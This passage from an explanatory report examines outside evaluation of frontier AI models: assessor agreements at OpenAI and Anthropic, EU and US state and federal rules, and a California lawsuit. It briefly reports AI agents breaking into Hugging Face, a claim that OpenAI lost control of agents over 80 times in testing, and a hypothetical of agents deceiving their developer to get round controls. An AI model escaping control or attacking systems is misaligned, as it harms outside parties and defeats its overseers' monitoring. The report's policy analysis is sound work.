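A committee can easily use a report that tests a company's stated claim, because it shows which part of the company's argument has failed. But assessors may never test what the company doesn't claim. If the coding assistant's builders claim only that it hasn't attacked their systems, an assessor could confirm this without learning that staff routinely ignore the assistant's warnings. The committee should therefore be able to add its own claims for assessors to test.

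Apollo worries that assessors' findings may not influence a company's decisions. Having assessors test the company's claims could help, if the company agrees beforehand to reopen any decision that relied on a claim they refute. Without that agreement, the company can rewrite the claim and leave the decision unchanged.

### Whether findings arrive before a decision

Transluce's agreement has the clearest route to the board because the Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, including those about internal models. But the terms don't tie delivery to any release. The six weeks starting in early December end in mid-January, and OpenAI can release other models before then. The system card for GPT-6.2 appeared the day after OpenAI announced the agreements.

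Apollo will publish two reports, but no reported term requires the board or the approver to read either before a release. The same is true of METR's assessment at OpenAI, though findings about a training run could help decide whether to deploy the resulting model or start another run. Goodfire's findings may lead to the fastest repairs because they go to the researchers working on the models, but those researchers could fix a serious fault without the approver learning of it.

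At Anthropic, METR's right to publish without approval makes it hard for executives to suppress a finding. But they may not learn of the finding before the model's release, because METR could finish its report afterward, as it did with its reviews of Claude Opus 4.6.

Assessors can influence a company without a formal role in its decisions. After the summer pilot, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards in use, although neither group had verified the fixes. Fixing a monitor costs far less than postponing a launch, so this is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would delay a launch if an assessor's finding warranted it.

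A company could close most of this gap by requiring that the approver and the board committee receive each assessor's latest unredacted findings, even if unfinished, before a major release, and that the approver reply in writing to each serious finding. OpenAI and Transluce intend to include information on how evaluation results inform release decisions in the assessment planned for early 2027, which would let Transluce check whether the people who approve models use those results.

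## What do laws and public commitments require?

OpenAI and Anthropic can release a model before their outside assessors finish, and the law mostly allows this. None of the laws below requires an AI company to get outside approval before releasing a new general-purpose model.

| Instrument | Must an evaluation come before deployment? | Must anyone outside the building team evaluate or check? | Who can stop a release? |
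|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Evaluation required, but the duty sets no date | No | The European Commission, once the model is on the market |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes, with a report to the Commission | Yes, with two exceptions | The company, if it finds the risks unacceptable |
| EU AI Act, most high-risk uses | Yes | No | National authorities, once the system is on the market |
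| California SB 53 | Summary due by release | No | Nobody, under this law |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Summary due by release | No | Nobody, under this law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Summary due by release | A yearly audit of the company, from 2028 | Nobody, on safety grounds |
| US memorandum M-25-21, high-impact uses by federal agencies | Yes | Yes, but the reviewer can work for the agency | The agency |

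### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires these companies to evaluate their models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

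Article 55 doesn't set a date for the evaluation or require outsiders to take part. Recital 114, in the Act's explanatory introduction, refers to evaluation, particularly before first release, through internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals alone don't create duties. A company that tested its model only with its own staff could therefore comply.

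The voluntary Code of Practice is more demanding. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company that signs the safety chapter must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the EU market. It must also send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a Model Report with the assessment results, the company's reasons for releasing the model and any reports by outside evaluators.

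The chapter lets a company acting in good faith send the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. The AI Office might therefore read the detailed evidence three weeks after release. The company's own committee cannot wait that long, because the assessment itself has to be complete before release.

#### The exceptions for outside evaluators

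The Code also asks for independent external evaluators in addition to the company's own, with two exceptions. A company doesn't need them if it can show that the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also go ahead without them if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The company has to justify using either exception in its Model Report.

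Both exceptions are reasonable, but the company is the first to judge whether they apply. If the coding assistant's builders underestimate a new version, they may conclude that it is as safe as the old one and skip the outside evaluators who could have corrected them. The second exception could reward a half-hearted search for evaluators, since a company can set security conditions that few small evaluators can meet.

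Signatories give outside evaluators access at no charge after release and promise not to retaliate against those who test and publish in good faith.

#### Enforcement after release

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from companies and test their models, either directly or through independent experts. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

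These powers give companies a strong reason to take evaluation seriously, but they apply after customers have the model. A recall can't retrieve published weights, and the Commission's silence about a Model Report doesn't mean it agrees with the report.

#### Self-assessment for high-risk uses

The Act has separate rules for AI systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and exams. Once those rules apply, a company will have to check that its system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. This check is called a conformity assessment, and for most of the listed uses the company does it itself.

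Under the EU AI Act, some biometric systems need an outside assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to certify products. So do products that already need one under other EU laws, such as many medical devices. A notified body can keep a product off the market by refusing to certify it, which is the closest the Act comes to an outside veto before release.

The Act is therefore clearer about when evaluation must happen for a program that sorts job applications than for the most capable general-purpose models. It usually does not require an outside assessor in either case. For high-risk systems, Recital 125 justifies the lack of this requirement partly by the limited experience of existing certifiers, and describes the approach as suitable for at least an initial phase.

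### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and put most of their duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They concern catastrophic risks, which California and Illinois define as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's threshold is 100 people, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

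California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. Before or when it releases a model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. A summary published on launch day can help customers, but it comes too late to inform the approval decision.

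The framework must also describe how the company reviews its assessments when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. This is the closest the law comes to requiring a review committee, but the company chooses the reviewers and their powers. A company that promises not to ship any model without the committee's verdict can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking that promise. The penalty makes the promise more credible, but it also gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep the framework vague.

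New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, follows a similar pattern. The version the legislature first passed would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. California also considered a stronger law. SB 1047 would have imposed safety and testing duties on developers of large models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

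#### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Like the California and New York laws, it requires a summary by the day of release. It also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party from 2028. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

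The auditor examines whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. This is different from evaluating a model. Suppose the coding assistant's builders promise in their framework to run a hacking test before each release. The auditor can discover that they skipped the test. But if they ran it with a faulty harness, the auditor may record that they kept their promise even though the test didn't show how well the assistant can hack. The audit may also take place months after the launch.

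Checking whether companies keep their promises is still useful, because a company is less likely to skip a review committee meeting if it has to show an auditor the minutes. Commenting on the bill before it was signed, the law firm Akerman pointed out that California and New York had no clear way to verify whether developers follow their published frameworks.

The law addresses several of the threats to independence described earlier. The auditor's pay can't depend on the result, and neither party can have a financial interest in the other. If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, it can't hire Goodfire as its auditor, though OpenAI could. The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but it can require the auditor to review them at the company's offices and restrict note-taking. The company must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report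 within 30 days of receiving it.

The developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as plants did in Gujarat before the trial. Illinois adds public reports and a ban on pay that depends on the findings, but not the random assignment or repeat checks that the trial introduced.

#### Internal models and employees

Under the Illinois law, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so internal use doesn't trigger the public report. Instead, large developers send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law would not have required a public report on OpenAI's internal prototype before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

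It is also unclear whether that attack would have counted as a critical safety incident, which developers must report within 72 hours. It caused no reported injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage. It might have qualified if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, but the law exempts evaluations designed to bring out such behaviour.

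The law protects safety employees who tell the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a serious danger. Large developers also have to provide an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with directors at least once a quarter. But the law doesn't protect reports to outside evaluators, so an employee who took the same concern to METR would have to rely on other laws or on the company's permission.

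The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, and regulators can't use it to reject a model as unsafe.

#### California's two laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the final text, developers do not have to hire one to develop or deploy a model (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

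AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors can sell or conduct the audits it covers, according to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors can't negotiate for a job with a company while taking part in an audit of it. This rule would cover the kind of job talks that AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment missed. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped that rule.

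SB 813 defines a covered audit as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, its rules may not cover a firm that only tests whether the coding assistant can break into networks, even though that firm's findings could matter more to a release decision than those of a covered audit.

### The US federal government

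Federal agencies have stricter rules for their own use of AI. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency has to test such a system before deployment and complete an impact assessment. The assessment includes a review by someone in the agency who wasn't directly involved in developing the system, and an official has to accept the remaining risk.

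This is close to the separation of jobs that a review committee provides, although the reviewer and the official may share a boss. Agencies that can't inspect a supplier's model can test it by sending it questions and studying the answers. Small, time-limited pilots can be exempt from the rules, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work.

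The federal government has asked less of the companies that build the models. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor can confirm that a company has a release process without testing any of the models that go through it.

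Two proposals in Congress would go further:

- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part before deployment, and could owe at least $1 million a day for deploying without complying.
- The draft Great American AI Act would have the federal government license and oversee independent verification organisations, and large developers would hire them to perform audits, according to DLA Piper (2026).

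Neither Hawley and Blumenthal's bill nor the draft Act appears to have become law by early December 2026. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill comes much closer to requiring evaluation before release. The draft Act would give the government some control over who can be an auditor, which Illinois lacks, but developers would still hire their own auditors.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can also sue under older laws. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

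The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about the safety of its development and testing. It also alleges that OpenAI's conduct amounts to a public nuisance, a harm that affects a whole community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Nobody has confirmed that these incidents were 80 separate cyberattacks.

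OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said the company has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court had ruled on the claims when the state filed them.

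In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, but the court could count them differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It is seeking a court order that would force OpenAI to use monitoring and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). That order could matter more than the penalties because it would govern testing decisions that the state's rules on public releases mostly leave to the company.

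### Should outside evaluation be mandatory before release?

Supporters of a mandate say the public shouldn't have to take a company's word for the safety of its own product. The Daily Herald reports that Daniel Didech, an Illinois state representative, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, where governments built safeguards so that people could trust the technology. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, though a yearly audit of compliance is easier to accept than letting an outsider delay a launch.

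A mandate could also put rivals on equal terms by making them all wait for a report. In the earlier invented example, a company lost 1 unit for each week it waited, so it lost 4 units over four weeks, more than the 2.92 that the stronger test saved. Suppose 0.6 units of each weekly loss come from customers who leave for a competitor. If every competitor has to wait, the company loses 1.6 units over four weeks, and waiting for the stronger test becomes worthwhile. The weaker test saved 0.62, which still wouldn't justify the wait, so a mandate that companies could satisfy with a weak test would do more harm than good in this example.

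Equal terms help a company that is waiting for its results, but not one that gets a bad result while a competitor passes and launches. Companies the law doesn't cover also don't have to wait.

Opponents doubt that there are enough good evaluators. Suppose ten companies each release six models a year, and each model needs three specialist evaluations of 20 business days. A team that works 220 days a year can complete 11 evaluations, so the 180 evaluations would require about 17 fully booked teams. In practice they would require more, because releases don't arrive at regular intervals. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start for audits in Illinois gives people roughly a year and a half to build expertise.

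Immature auditing methods are a harder problem, because training more evaluators won't solve it. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed SB 813 partly because AI auditing methods are still developing and vary between systems. It warned that designating auditors too early could favour particular benchmarks, and objected that the bill required no minimum experience or independently validated methods. It preferred risk management programmes and impact assessments by the companies.

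The group has an interest in lighter rules, but its warning about competence is sound. If the government certifies a poor evaluator, a committee may trust that evaluator's report more than it should. But having companies assess their own models doesn't solve this problem, because they rely on the same immature methods and are less independent.

The group also argued that SB 813 could make voluntary audits expected in practice. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the applicable standard is relevant evidence under the law, though it doesn't settle the case. Companies might therefore buy audits to protect themselves in court. That could increase outside scrutiny without a mandate, or create a market for cheap audits that satisfy lawyers.

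If a law requires only that an evaluation take place, companies have reason to choose the quickest evaluator who qualifies. A better rule would also specify how much access and time evaluators get, who chooses them, and who checks a sample of their work. It could apply only to models that might cause severe harm, so that scarce evaluators don't spend their time on minor updates.

To reduce delay, lawmakers could allow limited use while the evaluation continues, or let a company proceed if it can't find a qualified evaluator, as the Code of Practice does. To prevent abuse of the second exception, a regulator could search for an evaluator itself.
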